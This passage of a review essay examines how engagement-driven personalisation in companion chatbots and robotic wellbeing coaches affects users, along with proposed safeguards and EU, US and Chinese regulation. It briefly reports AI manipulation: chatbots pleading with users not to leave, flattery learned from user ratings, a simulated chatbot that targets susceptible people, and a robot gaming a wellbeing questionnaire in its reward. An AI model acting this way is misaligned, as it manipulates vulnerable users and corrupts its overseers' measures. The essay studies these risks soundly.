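*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best test of how a friendly manner affects users. The researchers made five versions of a language model by directly adjusting its internal activity, ranging from cold and formal to very keen on a relationship with the user. The keen versions joked, simulated emotion, claimed to have lived experiences and showed an interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to the versions and had them talk to the model for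 five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points out of 100 more engaging than the cold ones. By the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points, partly because people had come to find the cold versions more engaging. Helpfulness ratings hardly differed at any point. But people with a relationship-seeking version felt sadder when conversations ended, and this difference grew over the month. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future.

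The relationship-seeking versions improved people's mood slightly more after each conversation than the others did, but this benefit shrank over the weeks. At the end of the month, the difference in emotional health was 0.00 standard deviations, plus or minus 0.05. The difference in loneliness and social connection was 0.04 in favour of the relationship-seeking versions, and could plausibly have been zero. These margins are narrow enough to rule out all but a tiny benefit or harm from the friendlier manner. No study of robotic coaches has been large enough to do this.

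A designer who compared a warm coach with a plain one after a single session would probably choose the warm one. If the results carry over, most of that advantage would disappear within a month, and users would become more attached but no healthier. Kirk and colleagues point out that developers usually train models on preferences from single conversations, when a relationship-seeking manner is most appealing. They tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that newer ones were more relationship-seeking. That fits their explanation, but other changes in training could also account for the trend.

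The trial also casts some doubt on the value of personalisation. Half of the design gave the model access to the user's earlier conversations. People noticed (they rated its memory 84 out of 100, against 33 without access), but the access made no difference to how engaging they found the model or to their health.

None of these models learned from its users during the trial, so the trial tested a manner that training might produce, not the training itself. The participants were also having conversations, not doing structured exercises. Jeong's companion-like robot did improve wellbeing more than the instructor-like one, so perhaps warmth helps when it gets people to do something useful and achieves little in conversation alone.

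### Surveys of people with AI companions

Month-long trials can't show what happens to people who choose a companion and keep it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI and analysed chat histories from 237 of them for *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, which *Nature Human Behaviour* published in 2026. Only 12% gave companionship as their main reason for using Character.AI, but 51% described their chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "partner".

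People who used chatbots mainly for companionship reported lower wellbeing than other users, as did people who merely described the relationship as companionship and those whose chat histories contained more companionship. But people who used chatbots more intensively overall reported higher wellbeing in the survey. Together, all the factors in the main analysis explained only about 14% of the differences in wellbeing, so companionship can account for only a small part of them.

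A survey taken at one time can't show whether using chatbots for companionship lowers wellbeing or unhappy people are drawn to it. People with fewer friends were more likely to use chatbots this way, which makes the second explanation plausible. Stanford HAI's news article *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that intense use was associated with poor wellbeing among people with small social networks. But in the paper's own figures, intense use was linked to higher wellbeing, and more strongly in that group than in others.

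In *Living with AI Companions*, the same team (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed users again about a year later, but only 439 of the original 1,182 people in this larger sample took part. Heavier use at the start did not directly predict lower wellbeing a year later. It did predict heavier later use, and people who were then using chatbots more spent less time with others and reported lower wellbeing. These indirect links were very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations. The researchers also measured later chatbot use, time with people and wellbeing in the same survey, so losing touch with friends might have led people to chatbots instead of the reverse.

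*Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study in four English-speaking countries. Loneliness seemed to lead people to seek companionship from chatbots, and this may then have made them lonelier.

These studies compare people who use chatbots in different ways. They don't compare a chatbot trained for engagement with the same chatbot without that training, so even proof that chatbot companionship is harmful would not show that training for engagement caused the harm.

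The benefits also matter. *AI Companions* (Linthicum, 2026) summarises a report from a Stanford workshop co-organised with the AI company Anthropic. The report lists reduced loneliness, practice at social skills, a safe place to explore one's identity, and support for people who have few other options. It also lists the risks of dependency, isolation and manipulation, and treats the overall effect as an open question. Its contributors include Anthropic staff and several of the researchers behind the Character.AI surveys, so it isn't an outside review of that work, but its caution matches the evidence.

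The report describes companionship as "a mode of use, not only a product category", because people can turn a general assistant into a companion. They could do the same with a robotic coach, especially one that is kept in their home and greets them by name. A manufacturer that designed a robot for exercises might then find that its most engaged users wanted it mainly for company.

### What makers of companion robots aim for

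At least one maker of home robots says it rejects engagement as a goal. *The AI experts behind this adorable robot* (Banino, 2026) describes the Familiar, a furry robot that its makers expect to sell from 2027. They say it will learn its owners' routines and moods, nuzzle someone who seems stressed, and offer "gentle coaching", such as nudging someone who has been staring at a phone for too long. It would thus adapt to many of the same cues as a robotic coach.

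Ira Renfrew, a co-founder of the company, told Banino that success depends on "whether you end up more connected to your life", not on how much time people spend with the robot. Renfrew said the company's business model doesn't profit from engagement. Connecting people to their lives is a better aim than keeping their attention, and a company that sells a device has less reason to maximise the time people spend with it than one that sells advertisements. But the article does not explain how the company would measure that connection, or what signal the robot learns from. The robot might respond to someone using a phone by inviting them to go outside or to play with the robot, and only the first would clearly serve the stated aim. A robot that learned which invitation people accept more often could easily come to favour inviting them to play.

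Attachment can also cause harm when a product ends. Moxie was a small blue robot that many families bought as a companion for autistic and other neurodivergent children. Its maker, Embodied, announced in 2024 that it was closing, and the company could no longer pay for the servers the robots depended on. *What Happens When a Kid's Robot Best Friend Dies?* (Rowlands, 2026) quotes a report by Sara Harrison in *MIT Technology Review* that parents posted videos of crying children, and that one parent wrote that their autistic child was devastated.

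The most upsetting videos are the most likely to spread, so they can't show how most children reacted. The children's grief also doesn't prove that the robot was bad for them, since children grieve for pets that did them good. But because the children were attached to the robot, they felt the business's failure as a personal loss. The maker of a coach can reduce that risk by not encouraging more attachment than the exercises need. The Cambridge coach also depended on an outside company's servers, although the people it coached knew that their programme would last four weeks.

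Designers can also pursue emotional appeal without a learning algorithm. Robohub's *Research could guide the future design of social robots* (2026) describes a University of Glasgow study in which 24 volunteers viewed Qoobo, a cushion-like robot with a tail, through augmented-reality headsets. The headsets gave the robot different combinations of five faces and five kinds of voice, and the volunteers ranked them for clarity of emotion, empathy and how well they suited the robot. Animal-like and anime-style faces did best.

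The volunteers said that being able to read the robot's emotions was very important to them, but this had little influence on which designs they preferred. They also found human-like sounds easier to interpret than animal sounds but liked them less. The study did not measure wellbeing, and the volunteers only tried prototypes, so it can't show whether an appealing face is good or bad for an owner. For a coach, though, a clear expression may be useful even if it doesn't make the design more popular, for example to show that the robot is still listening during a long silence. A designer who chose a face by popularity alone might lose that clarity without noticing.

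## Safeguards proposed by coaches, researchers and lawmakers

Most prospective users of a robotic wellbeing coach want it to respond to their feelings, but some professional coaches would prefer it to respond less. The European Union has banned employers from using software to infer workers' emotions, with narrow exceptions. Researchers have proposed many safeguards between these positions but have tested few.

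### What users and coaches asked for

*Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* brings together three small studies at the University of Cambridge. In the first, three professional coaches and eight people who had done sessions with a human coach discussed a hypothetical robot. In the second, 20 students spent about half an hour doing positive psychology exercises with Pepper, a humanoid robot that adapted to their facial expressions. In the third, three of those students and two coaches edited a script for a robot to follow.

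Users in all three studies wanted the robots to adapt to them. The students wanted Pepper to pick up keywords from their answers and ask follow-up questions. One felt that Pepper had good questions and a good script but wasn't really listening. People liked Pepper's emotional responses when it judged their feelings correctly, but felt misunderstood when it didn't.

The coaches disagreed. One practised solution-focused coaching, which draws people's attention to the small ways they are already dealing with a problem. In its "miracle question", the coachee imagines that a miracle solved the problem overnight and describes the first signs of it they would notice in the morning. Practitioners word this question very carefully, so a robot that rephrased it to suit someone's mood could spoil it. This coach thought a robot could help people while adapting very little to their emotions, and that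 the benefit of adapting more might not justify the risk of a wrong response. The robot's memory would also need limits. In solution-focused coaching the coachee decides what is important, so the robot could keep a record of past topics but shouldn't raise them first.

The mindfulness coach in the third study took nearly the opposite view. The coach thought Pepper lacked compassion and wanted it to respond very differently to people who rated their mood 2 and people who rated it 10. The coach also wanted the robot to adapt to each person's strengths without storing personal data, but the robot can't do both over several sessions.

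The researchers mostly sided with the solution-focused coach. They recommend varying the robot's greetings and explanations but not the exercise itself, with somewhat more flexibility for mindfulness. This is sensible for a method that depends on precise wording, but the advice rests on the judgement of at most four coaches, and none of the studies compared a robot that altered the exercise with one that didn't.

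### Who owns the robot

For *Who Owns the Robot?* (2025), Axelsson, Cheong and colleagues held sessions with 22 people about the ethics of wellbeing robots. Six were visiting a science festival, 12 were attending a conference for women in computer science, and four were academics interested in the history and philosophy of science. The festival visitors did a short exercise with a robot, and the others watched a video of one.

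The academics said they would not use such a robot if their employer could access the data. They would feel watched, and they worried that an employer might require staff to use it to earn a "gold standard" for wellbeing. Employees would then have to "perform a type of wellness", and the robot could become a way to silence complaints. The academics were more willing to trust a robot owned by a healthcare provider.

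The employees who used the Cambridge coach at work were mostly positive about it, but this doesn't contradict the academics, because those employees had volunteered for a university study. Anyone who expected to feel spied on would have been less likely to sign up. An employer that made the robot compulsory would also get worse data, since employees trying to seem well would smile at the camera however they felt.

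Some participants asked who owned the robot when they meant who controlled the data. Axelsson and colleagues take this as a sign that people don't understand how a robot processes what it records, or realise that it may depend on other companies' software. Participants also wondered whether a wellbeing robot counts as a medical device. Regulators control medical devices strictly, but the rules for wellness products are unclear, so legal protection for a very personal conversation could depend on how the manufacturer describes the robot. The researchers recommend letting people refuse a robot without losing access to wellbeing support.

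### Whether people can give informed consent

Berzuk and colleagues argue that users give informed consent to a social robot only if they understand what it really does and decide for themselves to use it.

A robot can easily fail the first requirement, for example by closing its eyes while a camera elsewhere on its body keeps recording. The philosopher John Danaher considers this worse than giving a robot painted eyes that can't see, because people who think the robot has stopped watching may become less guarded. The Cambridge coach had a milder mismatch, because a coachee could know it was a machine but not guess that it didn't use their words to decide whether to stay with a subject.

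A researcher could explain that in a minute. The second requirement is harder to meet, because an explanation may not weaken the robot's influence. On this view, a designer's most important duty is to avoid influencing people's decision whether to use the robot. A designer whose robot pleaded with people not to leave, as some companion chatbots do, would clearly fail in that duty.

Berzuk and colleagues make a legal and philosophical argument, and did not test whether well-informed people make poor decisions about robots. They accept that some mismatch is unavoidable in a social robot, and suggest confining it to matters that have little effect on the decision to use it. They don't take the argument to the extreme, where it would also cast doubt on consent to human therapy, since therapists appeal to social instincts too.

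Andriella and colleagues note that people in robot studies usually agree to video and audio recording but may not know what the software will infer from the recordings. Researchers often withhold this information deliberately because it could change how participants behave. Someone who consents to being filmed has not clearly agreed to let a robot use their frown to choose its next question.

### Opinions as evidence

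Interviews and workshops are good at uncovering objections that designers have missed, and some of these objections need no further evidence. If employees don't want their employer to have recordings of them discussing their worries, that is a good reason not to give the employer access, whatever a trial finds about wellbeing.

They are much weaker evidence about what helps people. Participants in the first Cambridge study discussed an imaginary robot, and those in the second had met theirs only once. The language learners who disliked punishing feedback learned most from it, so people can be wrong about what works for them. Professional coaches know far more about the exercises, but their experience is with coaching by humans.

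One participant in the third study said that what people say to the robot may not matter, but "perhaps it matters what I say to myself". If most of the benefit comes from speaking one's thoughts aloud, the users and the solution-focused coach may both overestimate how much adaptation matters.

### Limits on what the robot adapts

The coaches mainly propose letting the robot adapt only within a fixed exercise. The Cambridge robot partly did this, choosing from three moves and always stopping after eight turns. Nobody has compared it with a freer robot running the same exercises. Wellbeing scores rose significantly with the adaptive coach but not with the earlier scripted one, which is slight evidence against the idea that a robot's own wording ruins an exercise. The drawback of a fixed exercise is that people may feel unheard, which was the complaint that led researchers to build adaptive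 coaches.

The robot could also adapt how it listens rather than the exercise itself. *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches* recommends nodding, murmurs such as "mm-hmm", and longer pauses than in ordinary conversation, because people need time to reflect. It cites an experiment in which a robot used people's gaze and filled pauses such as "um" to judge whether they had finished speaking. The robot interrupted less and people talked for longer. This seems one of the safest uses of non-verbal cues, since the robot doesn't need to guess what anyone is feeling. However, long pauses can confuse people, as participants in the third study couldn't tell whether a silent robot was listening, thinking or broken.

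Another proposal, from Andriella and colleagues, is that robots keep trying alternatives and introducing new material, because a robot that has found something a person likes may repeat it indefinitely. The main evidence comes from the puzzle tutor, whose random remarks worked about as well as personalised ones, but that study was too small to establish that variety helps.

A robot that tries alternatives will sometimes make a worse choice. Suppose the best question is worth 3 points to a coachee and the others are worth 2. A robot that asks one of the others a fifth of the time averages 2.8 points, a small loss. The loss would be much larger if one of the alternatives could upset the coachee badly. Unpredictability can also be very stressful for autistic children, so the researchers suggest introducing changes gradually and involving caregivers or clinicians.

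The simplest limit is not to personalise at all. Andriella and colleagues want designers to ask first whether personalisation is necessary, and to check that its apparent benefits don't come from novelty or the robot's physical presence. Their caution is reasonable because several of the controlled experiments found no clear benefit from adaptation. But ruling out personalisation entirely would mean losing benefits such as the extra words that children learned from the personalised storytelling robot.

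### Changes to the reward

Designers could include measured outcomes in the reward. The best example is the storytelling robot, which got half of its reward from what children learned. The researchers didn't compare it with the same robot rewarded only for engagement, so the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of this safeguard. No published study appears to have tried the safeguard with a wellbeing coach.

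Besides being slow to measure, wellbeing scores may be something the robot learns to influence. If a questionnaire score became part of the reward, a robot could raise it by ending each session with a happy memory just before the coachee filled in the form. It would help to have someone else give a different questionnaire some days later and keep those answers out of the reward, though this would cost more and some people wouldn't reply.

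Another safeguard is for the robot to question the coachee as well as watch them. When someone frowns, the robot could ask whether they want to stay with the subject or move on, which might show what the frown means better than a more accurate camera would. Andriella and colleagues recommend such questions to correct outdated assumptions. There is little direct evidence that the questions help, and no experiment seems to have compared a coach that asks with one that only watches. The Swahili robot's questions about enjoyment didn't improve learners' results, but its fixed rule for using the answers may have been wrong.

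Questions interrupt the exercise, and people may tire of them or contradict themselves. A participant in the Cambridge studies pointed out that people rarely give a straight answer about whether they are happy. Training on explicit answers can also reward flattery, as OpenAI found when it trained ChatGPT partly on users' ratings. A question about the exercise itself, such as "Did you write the letter?", is therefore more useful than "Did you like that?", which has much the same weakness as a smile.

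Andriella and colleagues also suggest aiming for productive engagement, the kind that leads to learning or recovery, rather than maximum engagement. A rehabilitation robot could do this by pointing out how much progress a patient has made. This is a better target, but the researchers say that how to measure it separately from frequency, duration and attachment is an open question. Until someone answers it, designers can't easily write productive engagement into a reward.

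### Control for the coachee

A coachee could have the right to see how the robot is adapting and to switch it off. Andriella and colleagues recommend signals that show when the robot is recording or using stored data, explanations on request, and controls for how much the robot senses in different situations. They also want the robot to reveal what it has inferred, because people can't tell from a list of recordings what the software has concluded.

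Some evidence supports this. The language tutor that explained each change it made improved both engagement and learning. In the hospital assistant experiment, people split almost evenly between the insistent robot and the reserved one, so letting them choose would probably have suited more of them than either version alone. Neither experiment tested what happens when a wellbeing coach shows people its estimate of their mood.

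A robot that announced in a shared office that someone seemed sad could embarrass them in front of their colleagues. Explanations also take time, and people without much technical confidence may never change the settings. Knowing that a session is being recorded can also affect what people say. One student in the Cambridge studies chose what to share partly because researchers would review the data later.

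Axelsson and colleagues cite research suggesting that companies may be unable to fulfil European law's right to erasure once they have trained a model on someone's data. Training a separate model for each person makes erasure easier, because the company can delete the whole model. But if the company has also used the person's sessions to train a shared model, deleting the personal model won't remove the sessions' influence on the shared one.

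A switch would also let people turn off useful challenges. Andriella and colleagues give the example of a person with diabetes who wants to eat many ice lollies. Always complying may harm the person, but a robot that often overrules people becomes controlling and loses their trust. The researchers recommend that designers work out such cases beforehand with users, ethicists and other experts. For instance, a coachee could decide at the start how hard the robot should push, then review that decision every few weeks with a person instead of the robot. No published study appears to have tested this arrangement with a wellbeing coach.

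### Expert oversight

The Cambridge researchers recommend that a person screen users before they meet a robotic coach, because robots can't reliably recognise a mental health crisis. They also want users to know in advance what will happen if something goes wrong.

Having two researchers monitor each session, as in the workplace study, is a reasonable precaution in research but would be very expensive in ordinary use. Two people monitoring a ten-minute session spend a total of 20 minutes, twice the time a human coach would need to lead the exercise. Reviewing a sample of sessions would be cheaper but would miss most problems. No study has measured how much harm such monitoring prevents, and researchers would find it hard to justify withholding it from people at risk to find out.

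Oversight also reduces privacy. The solution-focused coach thought a robot might keep secrets better than a clinician, who may have to share information with colleagues. At home, some people may prefer a robot that doesn't alert anybody, just as they would keep a diary private. Berzuk and colleagues add that a human supervisor is not a complete solution, because people may defer to a computer's judgement when they are supposed to check it.

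### Planned endings

Coaches consider their work done when a person no longer needs it. A designer could plan for that by setting a number of sessions, reviewing the person's goal at the end, and continuing only if there is a reason to. Axelsson and colleagues also suggest limiting when a robot is available, as therapists do. They point to a randomised trial of a therapy chatbot that improved people's mental health. Users talked to the chatbot "like a friend" and in the middle of the night, which the researchers think may be a sign of over-reliance. The night-time use could also mean that the chatbot helped people when nobody else was available.

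The closest test of a planned ending is the trial in which some autistic children gave up their home robot, which found both benefits and drawbacks. A planned ending suits coaching for a particular problem better than an open-ended practice such as mindfulness, and it reduces revenue for a company that charges a subscription.

Designers should also plan to delete the data a robot holds about its user. Andriella and colleagues point out that a robot's model of a person can remain after the person stops using the robot, and that keeping it can itself violate the person's privacy. Planning for deletion takes little effort if designers do it early, but most work on personalised robots concentrates on getting them into use.

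### Separate audits of autonomy and wellbeing

The last design proposal is to measure wellbeing and autonomy separately from engagement, so that a popular robot can still fail the evaluation. *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions* (Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale, 2025) provides a starting point, based on a review of 43 papers on social robots in care, education and the home, and on consultation with experts in the ethics of technology. Its list of concerns and values separates effects that a measure of engagement would combine. For example, it distinguishes making someone more independent from making them emotionally dependent on the robot, and helping people meet each other from replacing their company.

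The review also shows how limited the research is. Of the 43 papers, 24 were about healthcare, while manipulation, attachment and mental health were each the main subject of only one. All the authors worked in North America or Western Europe. Abbo and colleagues turned their list into a web tool for designers and ran a pilot study of whether it helps researchers identify relevant values. The pilot did not examine whether the robots those researchers go on to build are better for people.

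Audits of this kind are feasible, since the large chatbot trials measured loneliness, dependence and emotional health separately from use. Auditing robots this way would be difficult because it requires many participants, especially if the harm is rare. Suppose 2% of coachees are susceptible to harmful encouragement, as in the simulation where a chatbot learned to target such people. A study of 17 people, like the one at the Cambridge company, would have a 71% chance of including none of them. Researchers would need about 150 people for a 95% chance of including at least one, and many more to measure the harm reliably.

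### The European Union's AI Act

The two bans in the EU's AI Act that matter most for robotic coaches have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur.

One ban covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, and it can apply even if that effect was not the system's objective. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age or disability, as eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* explains. But the manipulation ban also requires significant harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it. A robot that encouraged someone to take drugs might well meet that condition, but one that spent months on pleasant chat while a coachee's procrastination stayed the same probably wouldn't. The ban does little to address the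 main worry about rewarding engagement, which is that the robot will neglect people's wellbeing.

The other ban, in Article 5 of the Act, covers AI systems that infer a person's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act's preamble mentions the imbalance of power in these settings, which also worried the academics in the workshop.

The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that, under the guidelines, software recognises emotion if it concludes that a person is happy, but not if it only detects a smile. The medical exception is narrow. *Understanding the EU AI Act's prohibited practices* (2025), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, discusses the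 draft guidelines and explains that the exception does not cover detecting general aspects of wellbeing. Even a system meant to detect burnout or depression at work would remain illegal.

CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices* gives examples that fall outside the ban, including inferring emotions from written text and detecting physical states such as fatigue. For robotic coaches, the rules probably work out as follows:

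| Robot used in the EU | Probable position |
|---|---|
| Office coach that infers emotions from faces or tone of voice | Banned |
| Office coach that uses only people's words and the length of their answers | Outside the emotion ban |
| School tutor that infers from children's faces how happy they are | Banned |
| Workplace exercise coach that detects fatigue | Outside the emotion ban |
| Home coach that infers emotions from faces | Allowed, but classed as high-risk |

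The second row is slightly uncertain, because the published example concerns written text and a robot would be transcribing speech.

The Cambridge coach worked in Britain, where the Act does not apply. If a company installed it in an EU office, the dispute would be over whether measuring facial valence counts as emotion recognition. A regulator would probably decide that it does, because the research team put valence in the reward for the information it carries about the coachee's emotional state. The manufacturer could argue that the software only measures how positive an expression looks, which resembles detecting a smile. The Act's medical exception would not cover the robot, since general wellbeing is not a medical reason.

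Removing the camera would solve that legal problem, but the other half of the reward, how long people talk, would remain because a robot can measure it without inferring any emotion. The ban therefore protects employees from one kind of surveillance but doesn't stop an employer's robot from learning to keep them talking. It also prevents an office robot from using an employee's face to detect that a question has upset them, so the robot would have to rely on their words or ask.

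The Act classes most emotion recognition that it does not ban as high-risk, which requires safeguards such as risk management and human oversight. These requirements are not yet in force. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, and those for stand-alone high-risk systems now start on 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026). *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the changes, says the amendment did not weaken any rules already in force, so the two bans still apply.

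Some robots may also count as machinery. According to a memorandum on the Northern Ireland Assembly's website, the amendment moves the high-risk requirements for machinery that contains AI into the EU's separate machinery rules. The change may matter more for a robot that helps patients move their arms than for a talking tabletop robot.

### American and Chinese rules on artificial companions

California and New York have laws on AI companions that aren't limited to software on a screen. California's Senate Bill 243, which took effect in January 2026, covers AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts stand-alone voice assistants only if they neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses. The law could therefore cover a talking home robot that remembers its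 owner, but probably not a coach with a fixed script.

New York's law, in force since November 2025, covers systems that simulate a sustained human relationship. To be covered, a system must remember earlier conversations to personalise later ones, ask unprompted emotional questions, and keep up a dialogue about personal matters. A robotic coach could easily do all three, although its maker might deny that it simulates a relationship. The law exempts systems that a business uses solely for internal purposes, so it may not cover an employer's coach, the kind the workshop participants feared most.

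The New York and California laws both require a plan for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. New York also requires reminders that the user isn't talking to a human, at least every three hours in a long conversation, and California requires similar reminders for children. A coach whose sessions last ten minutes would never reach the three-hour mark. Neither law restricts which signals a system may learn from. An early version of California's bill would have required companies to take steps against rewarding users unpredictably or encouraging them to use a chatbot more, but legislators removed this requirement before passing the bill.

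China's approach comes closer to regulating the designer's aim. In December 2025 its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally through text, sound or video, a definition broad enough to include many robots. The draft would bar providers from designing these services to be addictive or to replace human contact. Providers would also have to remind people to take a break after two hours of continuous use and make it easy to leave. The final rules may differ.

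The draft would also have required providers to assess users' emotions and their dependence on the service. This could help a company notice that a user is in trouble, but it requires the kind of inference that the EU forbids in offices and schools. It also relies on the company's software to judge both correctly, which software that reads faces often fails to do.

### Technical standards

Standards could fill some of the gaps, although companies can usually choose whether to follow them. IEEE 7014, published by the engineering organisation IEEE in 2024, covers the ethics of systems that detect emotions or simulate empathy, so it fits robotic coaches better than most standards do. The international safety standard for personal care robots, ISO 13482, does not appear to cover psychological or emotional safety, according to Axelsson and colleagues, and it excludes medical devices. They also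 found that services for auditing AI software are much more developed than those for robots. A company that wanted an independent check on whether its coach makes people dependent might struggle to find an auditor with an established method.
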